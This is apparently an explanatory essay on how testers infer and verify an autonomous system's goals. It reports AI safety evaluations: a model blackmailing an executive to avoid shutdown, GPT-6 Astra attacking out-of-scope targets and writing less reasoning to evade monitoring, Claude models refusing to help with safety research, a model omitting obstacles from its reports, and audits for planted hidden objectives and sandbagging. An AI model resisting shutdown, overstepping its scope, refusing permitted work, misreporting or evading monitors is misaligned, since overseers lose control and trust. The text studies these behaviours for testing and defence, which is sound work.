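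Real models do behave differently when they write that they are being tested. In the experiment where Claude blackmailed an executive at a fictional company to avoid being shut down, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

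That difference is large, but the runs were sorted by the model's own descriptions of the scenario. Perhaps whatever made it inclined to blackmail also made it describe the scenario as real. An intervention gives better evidence, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) carried one out in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid "covert actions", such as breaking a rule and hiding it, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers altered the reasoning to remove this awareness, covert actions became more common, so at least part of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

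How often current models recognise tests is harder to say, because researchers mostly count how often a model mentions that it might be in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows why this count may be too low. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when asked, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

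The experiments found no confirmed sabotage, though this finding has to be read with the twenty clean runs in mind. Both Claude models often refused to help with the research, citing concerns about its direction or about involvement in their own training. A refusal is at least easy to see, and a person can respond by asking why or giving the work to someone else.

### An attack that nobody requested

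AISI reported a much less reassuring result in September 2026. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI examined whether the model would attack real systems outside a security test, as AI agents had done in several earlier incidents. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model hard security challenges in which it had to break into a specified target. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on, and here that software belonged to outsiders.

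To test GPT-6 Astra, the researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Another language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, played the computers, the network and the people, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. Most scenarios opened with a compaction message that described many failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The message didn't suggest attacking outsiders. The researchers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, separate filters meant to block this sort of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

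*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios than the other two. Some runs ended before an attack could be completed, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

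These figures don't estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and left out a safeguard that would probably have blocked much of it. The comparison between models is more informative, since Astra and Sol faced the same kind of temptation.

A small change to the instructions helps researchers infer goals from behaviour. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing and added a one-sentence instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

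The added sentence reduced attacks from 52% to 8%. If Astra had only misunderstood the original scope, the attacks should have stopped entirely, and if it had wanted to attack outsiders for its own reasons, they probably wouldn't have fallen so much. The results fit better with a model that was still trying to solve the assigned challenge and treated its limits as open to interpretation. In the terms used for the minefield robot, it set itself a sub-goal nobody had approved and decided for itself how much a limit should count. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because fifty runs of ten scenarios are much less informative than fifty independent ones.

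Astra's requests for permission support the same conclusion. In those ten scenarios, it asked at least once about a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Neither of the older models ever asked, so a tester who counted requests for permission as a sign of restraint would have ranked Astra the most restrained of the three.

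The main doubt about the result is whether Astra thought any of it was real. It questioned this more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave the artificial setting as its reason for attacking. The researchers had tried to remove clues that the setting was artificial. For example, they gave the simulating model tools for details it tended to get wrong, and let it go back and correct an error that Astra had noticed. They can't say how much of the increase between models comes from this awareness.

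In the blackmail experiment, the model behaved better when it said it was being tested. Here, suspecting a test may have made the model behave worse, because attacking an imaginary victim does no harm. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour.

Souly and colleagues offer several reasons to worry anyway. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to have found errors in the simulation that weren't there. In one run, it called a 64-character string fake, saying it had only 63 characters. Astra's suspicion may have been as much an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them. Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the victims existed. This shows that Astra didn't reliably follow its instructions, but it is less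 helpful for estimating how likely Astra is to harm a real company.

OpenAI reached a different overall judgement in its own safety report, which describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests show. Both findings could be correct, because a model might overstep less often in everyday coding but more often after a long series of failures.

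*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports AISI's results for a newer model, but those tests measured whether the models could find a way into a well-defended network. AISI sets rules for each task in its capability tests, and its staff read the transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. That protects the estimate of what a model can do, but it doesn't provide a new figure for how often GPT-6.2 Astra would attack an outsider. The old figure is a poor substitute after the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

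## Examining a system's reasons and internal workings

The experiments on Astra couldn't fully show why it attacked outsiders. A tester who watches the minefield robot start with the northern lane has the same problem on a smaller scale. When several goals could explain the behaviour, the tester can ask the system why it made its choice, or look at what happened inside it.

### Asking for reasons

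Porter and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate a system's choice of goals. Testers can use intermediate outcome measures to help link each choice to results, or experts can judge how the system chooses. Armed forces already use expert judgment to certify people in tactics. Instructors look for some signs they can observe directly, but these aren't reliable enough on their own, so they also ask the student to explain any questionable decision. They then judge how the student sees the problem and whether the reasoning is sound.

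The robot that starts near the houses only because the ground there is flat could have the same record as one that starts there to protect the residents. But if each robot gives its real reason, the officer can predict that they will choose differently in a hillside village, even though neither has seen one. Reasons are more useful than past results for predicting new cases because a reason works like a rule, which also applies to fields that nobody has tried.

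Reasons also let an instructor fail a student whose bad plan happened to work, or pass one whose good plan failed in a storm.

This method assumes that the stated reason is the one that produced the choice. Even people often can't give that reason. Porter and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson for the point that people don't have access to all the information behind their decisions. They use this point to explain why rules taken from experts often make poor computer programs, but it also applies to a student explaining a plan. The method also assumes that the examiner can recognise a good reason, which is easier when the examiner and the student learned tactics from the same manuals.

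An instructor can partly check an explanation by changing the problem. A student who claims to be protecting residents should still start near the houses when they are on a hill. If the student heads for the flat ground instead, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

Porter and colleagues distinguish a system that can explain its decisions from a transparent one, where testers know which information causes which decisions. They prefer a system that can explain itself for judging goals, and they consider giving experts a description of how the system sets goals a mitigation at best. But if a system might give a misleading account of itself, transparency is probably preferable, because it doesn't require testers to trust what the system says.

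### Building a decision model

Porter and colleagues use the term "decision model" for a tested account of what drives a system's decisions. Everyone has a decision model for a simple landmine, which is that pressure sets it off. We can therefore predict, without testing it, that it won't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. A sentry robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close does a similar job, but we can't predict its behaviour this way without knowing how it recognises enemies and judges distance.

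Testers first need a model of how the system makes decisions. If programmers wrote the robot's rules by hand, testers can read them. One rule might be to start with the lane nearest an occupied house unless the slope is above 15 degrees. Neural networks have no such rules, so testers have to infer how a network decides by changing the inputs and seeing which changes affect the output. For example, they could cover parts of a photograph to find out which parts made the network call an object a mine.

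Some designs combine the two, and Porter and colleagues mention one that would suit goals well, in which a neural network interprets the sensor readings and written rules set the goals. Testers could then read the rules and feed them invented situations directly ("house to the north, two hours to dusk") to see which goals result. They would still have to test the parts together, because the network's errors would carry through to the rules. Most language-model agents in 2026 lack this separation, since the same network interprets the situation and plans what to do.

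Inferring a model from data is especially hard for a system that moves. Recorded video is fine for testing a program that only labels images, but a drone that can't identify an object may fly closer, and a recording can't show what the drone would see from there. Testers therefore need a simulation or a live trial. To trust the simulation, they have to know that it includes everything that affects the drone's decisions, which is what they were trying to find out. In practice, they use a simulation to justify a limited live trial, then use the trial to correct the simulation.

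Developers can also obstruct testing. In the programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered, developers refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to allow instruments on them, because they wanted to protect their algorithms. Testers can therefore be unable to see how a system works even when its developers understand it well.

Once testers have a model, they should check whether the method it describes could work. If a car finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines, testers can tell without a trial that it will fail on gravel. This check takes little effort, but it can only rule a system out. Passing it doesn't show that the car actually looks for painted lines.

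To find that out, testers compare the model's predictions with the system's behaviour, first in simulation and then in more realistic conditions, and look for cases where the predictions fail. The choice of cases matters more than their number. Suppose testers have two models of the robot that they think equally likely, one in which it starts near the houses and one in which it starts on the flattest ground. They expect the robot to follow its rule 90% of the time when it has two lanes to choose from. A thousand more fields with houses on flat ground would leave the odds at 1 to 1, because both models predict the same choice there. If the robot starts near the houses in one field where they stand on a hill, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first model. After three such results, they are 729 to 1.

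A prediction can be wrong for reasons other than a flaw in the model. If the robot drove past a house because its camera had failed, that is little evidence of how the robot chooses lanes.

Finally, someone has to accredit the model, which means accepting it for a stated use. A commander deciding whether to send the robot into a wet field may need only a rough model, while a tester who wants to estimate results between test points needs a more exact one. Porter and colleagues also want the judgement to vary with conditions. A model might have a 95% chance of predicting the robot's behaviour acceptably in open country and 60% near buildings, and people learn more from those two figures than from a single pass.

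### Why good surprises count against the model

Most testers look for places where performance suddenly gets worse. Porter and colleagues think testers should look for places where their own *predictions* suddenly get worse, even if the system does well there.

Suppose the robot stops at the edge of a field while some children cross, although the testers' model of it doesn't include any response to people. Stopping would raise the robot's mission score, but the testers don't know why it stopped. It may have detected the children, or it may only have detected movement, in which case it won't stop for a child who is sitting still. The stop also shows that the model leaves out something that affects the robot's decisions, so the testers should be less confident of the model's predictions in fields they haven't tried.

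A predictable fault can be easier to tolerate, because a commander can plan around it. The children's safety is still a good result, but it also suggests that the testers don't fully understand the robot. A single score for both the result and the testers' understanding would hide that gap.

### Recording what happens inside

When a robot does something unexpected, its behaviour often doesn't show which step went wrong. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two incidents in which a Tesla in semi-autonomous mode drove into a stationary fire engine at 60 miles per hour. The cause could have been a hardware failure, a software defect or a deliberate design choice, and each would need a different remedy. The researchers concluded that mission results and black-box tests alone can't establish whether such a system's decisions are dependable. They also warned that testers will need a new account of what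 good decision-making looks like inside the system, because a recording is of little use to testers who don't know what it should contain.

Porter and colleagues recommend that nearly every autonomous system have a built-in way to record its own data, including at least the inputs it received and what it did. Human observers taking notes can't do this well, partly because they group together situations that the machine treats as different. Two fields that an observer would describe as "grassy, dry, one house" may produce quite different readings from a robot's sensors.

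Ideally the recording also includes the steps in between, such as how the robot identified an object and which goal it was pursuing. If the log contains "house detected, distance 8 metres, limit overridden to finish by dusk", the tester knows that perception worked and that the fault lies in how the robot weighed the limit against the deadline. The same equipment can log shadow decisions, which a system makes but isn't allowed to carry out. The equipment needs protection, because an enemy who could read the logs might learn how the robot works, and one who could alter them might corrupt its later training.

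The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook calls this kind of recording "cognitive instrumentation" and describes it as an emerging solution for use during tests. The recording covers sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision. This should help testers tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook also recommends changing the test conditions to see how the system responds, which would let testers check the log against the system's behaviour.

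It says that the method reduces the problem of black-box components by making their workings visible. But it warns that recording may not make a system understandable, especially its AI components, and that tools for the method are lacking. For goals, the warning seems more important than the promised benefit. A system built from separate modules has an obvious place to record the current goal, but Porter and colleagues point out that in a neural network it isn't clear what to record beyond the inputs and the final output. Testers could save every number the network computes and still not know which, if any, represents a goal.

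### When a model writes its reasoning down

Unlike other neural networks, many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, in a text called a chain of thought. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a position paper urging developers to make use of this. Crouse (2025) reports in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* that they argued people can monitor these chains for an "intent to misbehave", and that the text sometimes reveals a model pursuing one goal while hiding it behind another. The written reasoning is close to what the tactics instructor wants, though the model produces it without being asked.

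The text may be *unfaithful*, meaning it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. It may also be hard to monitor because it leaves out something important, even if everything in it is accurate. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on faithfulness, describes research showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor for this reason. For example, the robot might write that the northern lane is dry and that its battery will last, both of which influenced its choice, but leave out that the lane also leads to the village it wants to map.

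Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they delete most of its reasoning, the deleted part probably wasn't needed.

Another test uses hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, chosen at random. They examined the model's reasoning only in cases where it switched to the professor's answer, since the hint had presumably influenced it. Researchers often score such tests by checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

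The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Perhaps the professor's opinion led the model to look for arguments for that answer, and the model then chose the answer because of those arguments. This is a fair defence of the model's faithfulness, but it does little to reassure someone monitoring the model's goals. If a stranger's remark could send the robot to a different lane, the officer would want to know about the remark, even if the robot's stated reasons were its real ones.

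It is also unclear how far these results apply to agents. *Lie to Me* reports an earlier finding that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, rather than being a fixed property of a model, and a short quiz question is very different from two days of work on a computer network. A long task may even be easier to monitor, if the model has to write its reasoning down to complete it. Crouse quotes the position paper as saying that it was unclear how much models reasoned in writing because they had to and how much because they tended to. If models only tend to reason in writing, later training could remove that tendency.

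### Less revealing reasoning in Astra

OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people can monitor its reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI also tested how well models can control their written reasoning by giving them instructions about it in more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. If a model can hardly control its written reasoning, it would have trouble faking innocent-looking reasoning, so such reasoning is fairly good evidence that the model is not hiding anything. The same text from Astra is weaker evidence because Astra could fake it more easily, even if it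 never does.

When OpenAI told Astra that people were monitoring its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote down much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks had no written reasoning at all, only a series of commands. A monitor could still see the commands but would have to infer the goal from behaviour, which monitoring the reasoning was meant to avoid.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overstate this. Most of the findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) similarly reports that Astra can't yet consistently disguise its methods on complicated problems, though it is getting better at this. So monitoring may still work best on complicated tasks,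 where a mistaken goal could do a lot of damage.

Financial Express reports that in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks, Astra often recognised the scope of its task in its written reasoning and went beyond it anyway. This is further evidence that it hadn't misunderstood its instructions. When a model writes that it is about to break a limit, that is useful evidence even if the model doesn't write everything down, but the absence of such an admission is much harder to interpret.

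The trend seems to have continued with a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report, which found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Leaving out obstacles makes a poor plan look sound, so this should worry anyone who intends to judge a system by asking for its reasons.

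Changes in design could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers in Astra, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more work without writing anything. The safety experts it describes mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people couldn't read a model's reasoning at all. They were less worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

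OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. It treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm. That is sensible for preventing harm, but the other layers, such as cutting a model off from the internet, don't show what the model is trying to do.

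### Searching for planted objectives

A model may leave its goal out of what it writes, so researchers can look for other signs of it. To test their methods, they give a model a hidden goal and ask people who don't know the goal to find it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can check the answers.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. It also describes an exercise in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

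Such exercises are hard to repeat because human auditors can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the auditors with an AI agent. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, training source and method, 56 in all.

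The investigating agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
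| A second AI writes many openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked from outside the model. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

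Tools that read the model's internal state did less well overall, but they helped in some cases. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks up the numbers inside a network into features that people can often label. In a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with the autoencoder, and in 14 with an "activation oracle", a second model trained to describe such numbers in words. With two of the outside tools, it discovered the bias in 15.

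The results for the honesty tool suggest that asking a model for its reasons can mislead. After researchers adjusted a model's internal state towards honesty, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

In other cases a tool found the evidence but the agent failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person or a stronger agent might have done better, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. These figures are therefore a poor estimate of the most such tools can achieve.

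How researchers had planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It fell to 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from demonstrations and received the stronger training, and there no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

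Also, not all of these behaviours are clearly goals. Flattering the user is a habit that a system can have without trying to achieve anything. A secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions is closer to a goal, but it might be only a learned way of answering certain questions. Finding such a behaviour doesn't show that the model would make plans to serve it.

### From planted objectives to unknown ones

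Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a method that doesn't rely on finding the right question. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small part of the model. If the behaviour is already there, the model should pick it up more easily than a model that has to learn it from scratch. They measured this as

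R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. An R near 1 means a small change was enough to bring out the behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers made five models misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their replies. In that situation, one model argued against its own shutdown and another left out obvious risks. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the five from harmless versions. With 5% of the parameters trained, each of the five showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its harmless version did.

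This could help with the minefield robot. If it breaks the ten-metre rule only when it detects no observers, testers might never create the situation that reveals this. They could instead train copies of it and of a robot known to keep the rule on examples of driving too close to houses, and see which learns the behaviour more easily. They would first have to suspect that the robot's hidden behaviour involves that subject, but the examples wouldn't have to match the behaviour exactly. Related examples worked on seven of the AuditBench behaviours, which were planted in a smaller model this time.

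Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. With 5% of the trainable parameters changed, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the model wasn't known to have (lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs). This is better evidence than a planted behaviour would provide, but other researchers had already found the false claims with a large search, and the method's inventors haven't yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

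An unknown objective may be harder to find than a planted one. Planting a behaviour takes a short, narrow round of training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training. Auditors also keep looking for a planted objective because they know it is there. With an ordinary model, they have to decide when to stop, and finding nothing could mean that nothing is there or that the search was poor.

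Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot has a hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 58% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it catches only 22.2%, the chance falls only to about 8%, which hardly justifies the audit. For an objective that nobody planted, the officer doesn't know which detection rate applies, or whether the true rate is lower than both.

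The assumption about false alarms is doubtful too. The agent in AuditBench always made ten guesses, and a judge who knew the answer checked whether one was right. A real model would have no such judge, so the officer would have a list of ten possible objectives, most or all of them wrong, and would have to test the robot for each.

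## Proving limits on goals and enforcing them during operation

Auditors have to search a language model for hidden objectives because nobody wrote its goals in a form people can read. Engineers can instead build a system whose goals are explicit entries in a program, then use software to check every choice the program could make. They can also attach a separate device that monitors the system as it runs and stops it if it reaches a fixed limit.

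### Checking choices instead of outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, proposed proving what a machine will choose given what it believes, rather than what will happen as a result. They wanted to show that it never deliberately takes an option it believes to be unsafe. Such a machine could still cause an accident if its information was wrong.

They argue that nobody can model the world precisely enough to prove what an action will do. They also point out that we judge people in a similar way, usually saying that someone acted safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest choice, even if it turned out badly. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but engineers can examine the program that replaces the pilot.

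The method requires a hybrid design like the one Porter and colleagues mention, with written rules for the important decisions. These rules belong to a program called an agent, which has beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the agent's memory, such as "house nearby", and a plan is a rule for what the agent does when it has certain goals and beliefs. Separate control software reduces sensor readings to yes-or-no beliefs, so the agent has to handle far fewer situations than the world contains.

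A program called a *model checker* then tries every sequence of inputs that the agent could receive. If an object might or might not be a mine, the checker tries both possibilities. Fisher and colleagues used a checker called AJPF, which runs the agent's actual code instead of a simplified model of it. This is slower, but it avoids the risk that the model and the code differ. If any sequence breaks a stated rule, the checker returns that sequence as a counterexample.

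### A rule for the minefield robot

Suppose the robot must never adopt the goal of disarming a mine without an officer's approval for that mine. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things change over time. For each mine *m*, the rule is

□(G disarm(*m*) ⇒ B approved(*m*))

Here □ means "at every moment", G means the robot has the goal, B means it believes the statement, and ⇒ means "implies". The formula is slightly stricter than the sentence, because it also forbids the robot from keeping the goal after it learns that the officer has withdrawn approval. Fisher and colleagues checked a rule of the same form for an unmanned aircraft, which must believe it has clearance to taxi if it believes it is taxiing.

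Suppose the programmers give the robot three plans:

- When it finds a mine, it asks for approval to disarm it.
- If it gets no reply within a minute, it drives on to the next object.
- When an approval arrives, it adopts the goal of disarming the mine in front of it.

These plans look reasonable, and they would pass most field tests if the officer usually replied within a minute. But the checker also tries late replies, and it finds this path:

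| Step | Event | Approvals the robot believes it has | Disarming goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It finds mine 1 and asks for approval | none | none |
| 2 | A minute passes, so it drives on | none | none |
| 3 | It finds mine 2 and asks for approval | none | none |
| 4 | Approval for mine 1 arrives | mine 1 | none |
| 5 | It follows the third plan | mine 1 | mine 2 |

At step 5 the robot has the goal of disarming mine 2 but doesn't believe it has approval for mine 2, which breaks the rule. The programmers can change the third plan so that the robot disarms the mine named in the approval. They then have to rerun the check, because the robot may now have to drive back to mine 1, and approval for mine 2 might arrive on the way.

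Fisher and colleagues found a similar fault in satellite software when an attempted proof failed. If a request to move arrived while the satellite was returning to its path, it could end up trying to go to two places at once. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) note in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that the code was not originally written with verification in mind, so the method can find faults in more than specially prepared examples.

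A successful check covers only the cases that somebody listed. AJPF's language can't express "for every mine", so its users have to name each one. Dennis and colleagues proved that if a search robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square, but only for a grid of nine squares. Likewise, a check with two mines doesn't by itself establish anything about a field with two hundred.

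### What the proof leaves open

Suppose the officer refuses permission, but a fault in the radio software records the reply as an approval. The robot adopts the goal of disarming the mine and believes that it has approval, so it hasn't broken the rule. To prove that it disarms only what the officer really approved, engineers need another assumption:

□(B approved(*m*) ⇒ approved(*m*))

Dennis and colleagues can prove that their search robot will find a person only by assuming that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. Stating these assumptions lets people test them, but the proof does not show that they are true. If the minefield robot's radio records one refusal in 10,000 as an approval, and the officer refuses twenty requests a day, the robot will set out to disarm a mine against orders about once every 500 days.

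The robot can also cause harm by misidentifying an object. If it mistakes a mine for scrap metal and drags it out of the lane, it never adopts the goal of disarming anything, so it follows the rule even if the mine explodes.

The rule also depends on what the programmers called the goal. A robot that cuts a fuse while pursuing a goal named "remove obstruction" hasn't adopted the goal named "disarm". The programmers could forbid the robot to cut a fuse without approval, but they would need to think of every other action that might have the same effect.

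By 2013, Fisher and colleagues had not dealt with uncertainty, and had not considered planning or learning in any detail. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes a partial answer to uncertainty, where an agent uses a model checker during operation to examine the probable consequences of its choices. This makes the agent's decisions depend more on the accuracy of the probabilities someone gave it.

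Engineers still recommend explicit agents for dangerous work. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) chooses one partly so people can verify its executive decisions. It also suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language, so people without training in logic can check whether the formulas match what was wanted. But most language-model agents don't have a readable set of plans to check, so this kind of proof can't be done for them.

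### Machines built to select goals

The minefield robot's programmers wrote all its goals in advance. Researchers in *goal reasoning* study agents that can choose and change their goals as they work. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, recommends such agents when a person isn't always available and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation beforehand. Underwater vehicles, for example, may be out of contact for weeks and encounter fishing nets, strong currents and other vessels.

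Aha describes a simple version in which the agent predicts what should happen after each step of its plan. If something else happens, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal, and decides which goal to pursue next. For example, if the minefield robot expects dry ground and finds water, it might conclude that a pipe has burst and decide to mark the flooded area before returning to its lane.

One way to limit such an agent is to give it a fixed list of goals. In the architecture Sifakis and Harel propose in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2022), the agent selects a set of predefined goals that are compatible with one another and suit the situation. If the minefield robot's list has only clearing lanes, marking objects and disarming approved mines, it can't adopt the goal of mapping the village. But listed goals often leave details for the agent to choose. If the list includes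 "go to position (*x*, *y*) and photograph it", the robot could map the whole village by repeating that goal with different positions.

Designers can also restrict when an agent may adopt a goal. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (2022) gives each type of goal a precondition that must be met before the agent can form the goal. Making approval a precondition for disarming would build the rule from the earlier example into the robot, although a false record of approval would still satisfy the precondition. Aha's group also developed a "Goal Lifecycle", which attaches constraints to a goal and adds more as the agent selects it, plans for it and carries it out. The ten-metre rule could stay attached to the goal of clearing a lane even when the robot changes its plan.

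A person can also correct an agent's choice of goals. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a trainer watches an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task and can suggest a different goal from the one it selected. The system then updates its rules to follow the trainer's choice in similar situations. This may improve the agent's choices, but engineers would have to redo any proof about the old rules after each correction.

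Sifakis and Harel also want agents to be able to add new goals in unforeseen situations. A proof about the original set of goals would not cover those additions. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) keeps new goals closer to the original ones by generating them from higher-level objectives. Every new goal then serves an objective the agent already had, but the goal may still be a terrible way to achieve that objective, as in Russell's example of giving people tumours in order to cure cancer.

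Model checkers can help choose goals as well as check them. Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) used one in *GRAVITAS* to solve planning and goal-reasoning problems directly, and demonstrated the approach on a simulated survey by an underwater vehicle. The plans come from the same kind of search that would otherwise check them, so they meet the stated requirements if the model of the sea and the vehicle is right.

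### Enforcing a limit while the system runs

Sifakis and Harel doubt that engineers can identify every cause of danger while designing an autonomous system, and describe a trend towards catching problems during operation. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends one such method, run-time assurance, for tests. It puts a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomous software that can take control and bring the system to a safe condition. Engineers don't need to know how the software makes its decisions to use the wrapper, so it can be used with a neural network that nobody understands.

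A typical wrapper has three parts. A monitor measures what the system is doing, a switching rule determines when to take control from the main software, and a simpler backup controller takes over. For the minefield robot, the backup might only apply the brakes.

The switching rule has to act before the robot reaches the limit. Suppose the robot is driving towards a house at 2 metres per second. Its brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

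*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 3 metres

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay and *a* is the deceleration. If its measured position could be wrong by half a metre, the backup has to take over at 13.5 metres to keep the robot ten metres away. On wet ground that halves the braking force, the robot would need 5 metres to stop. It could then end up only 8 metres from the house, even though the wrapper worked exactly as its designers intended.

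The same reasoning applies to other limits. Let S be the set of states that the limit permits, and let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system in S from then on. The switching rule allows the main software to act only if every state that could result is in R. If the system starts in R, each permitted action leaves it in R. When the rule blocks an action, the system is still in R, so the backup can keep it within the limit. This argument holds whatever the main software is trying to do, even if it has adopted a goal that nobody wanted.

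But it requires a safe state that the system can still reach. A ground robot can often stop, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. Stopping may be dangerous even for the minefield robot once it has half disarmed a mine, so the wrapper would have to check for approval before the robot touches the mine.

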